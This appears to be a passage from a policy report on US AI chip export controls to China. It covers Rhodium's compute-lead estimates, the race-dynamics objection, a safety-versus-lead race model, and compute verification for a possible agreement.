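Rhodium modelled both approaches. In one scenario, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces strict controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing the United States would have than Chinese companies.

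| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the model, strict controls leave the United States at least as far ahead in 2030 as allowing rentals would, even if they backfire by speeding up China's own chip production. If strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and rentals would have kept it slow, the American lead is five to one under either policy. If the controls speed up Chinese production by less than that, they leave the United States further ahead. However, the model stops at 2030, and a China with a strong chip industry would be much harder to restrict after that.

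Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 imports also count against the idea that looser rules would keep China dependent.

### Do the controls make a race more dangerous?

Another objection is that controls make both countries rush. If Chinese leaders think the United States is trying to keep China permanently behind, they have more reason to build powerful AI quickly and less reason to discuss its dangers. The controls may also be a response to a race that China hasn't fully joined. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most things people can.

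Supporters of controls reply that a large lead would let American developers be cautious. Rhodium describes this argument as it applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If that is as dangerous as Anthropic and others say, American developers should slow down before they reach it, but they can risk doing so only if China is slower too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, adds that selling chips to China has already pushed American companies to move faster.

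A simple model helps to show where the two sides disagree. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams competing to build a powerful AI. With two teams, each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. More safety means slower progress. The leader is ahead by Δ, and *e* measures how much each team minds losing to the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If both teams know where they stand, the leader's safety level is

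s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. Doubling the lead raises that to 0.8. But if the policy that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, safety falls back to 0.4.

Controls should be judged by whether they widen the U.S. lead more than they increase hostility. Rhodium's figures suggest that strict enforcement could roughly double the lead in computing by 2027. The lead in models would probably grow less, since Chinese developers have other ways to keep up.

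Hostility is harder to measure, but controls evidently make cooperation more awkward without ruling it out. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese officials objected to U.S. restrictions. Yet in November 2024, with the chip controls in force, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States also signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to computers.

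If the U.S. and Chinese governments ever agreed to slow AI development, each would need to know roughly how much computing power the other had and where it was. They are far from knowing that now, as the best public estimate of China's total ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Location checks and reports from cloud providers would narrow that range. Washington wants these tools to enforce its restrictions, but an agreement would need very similar ones, and China would be more likely to accept them if they also applied to American data centres.
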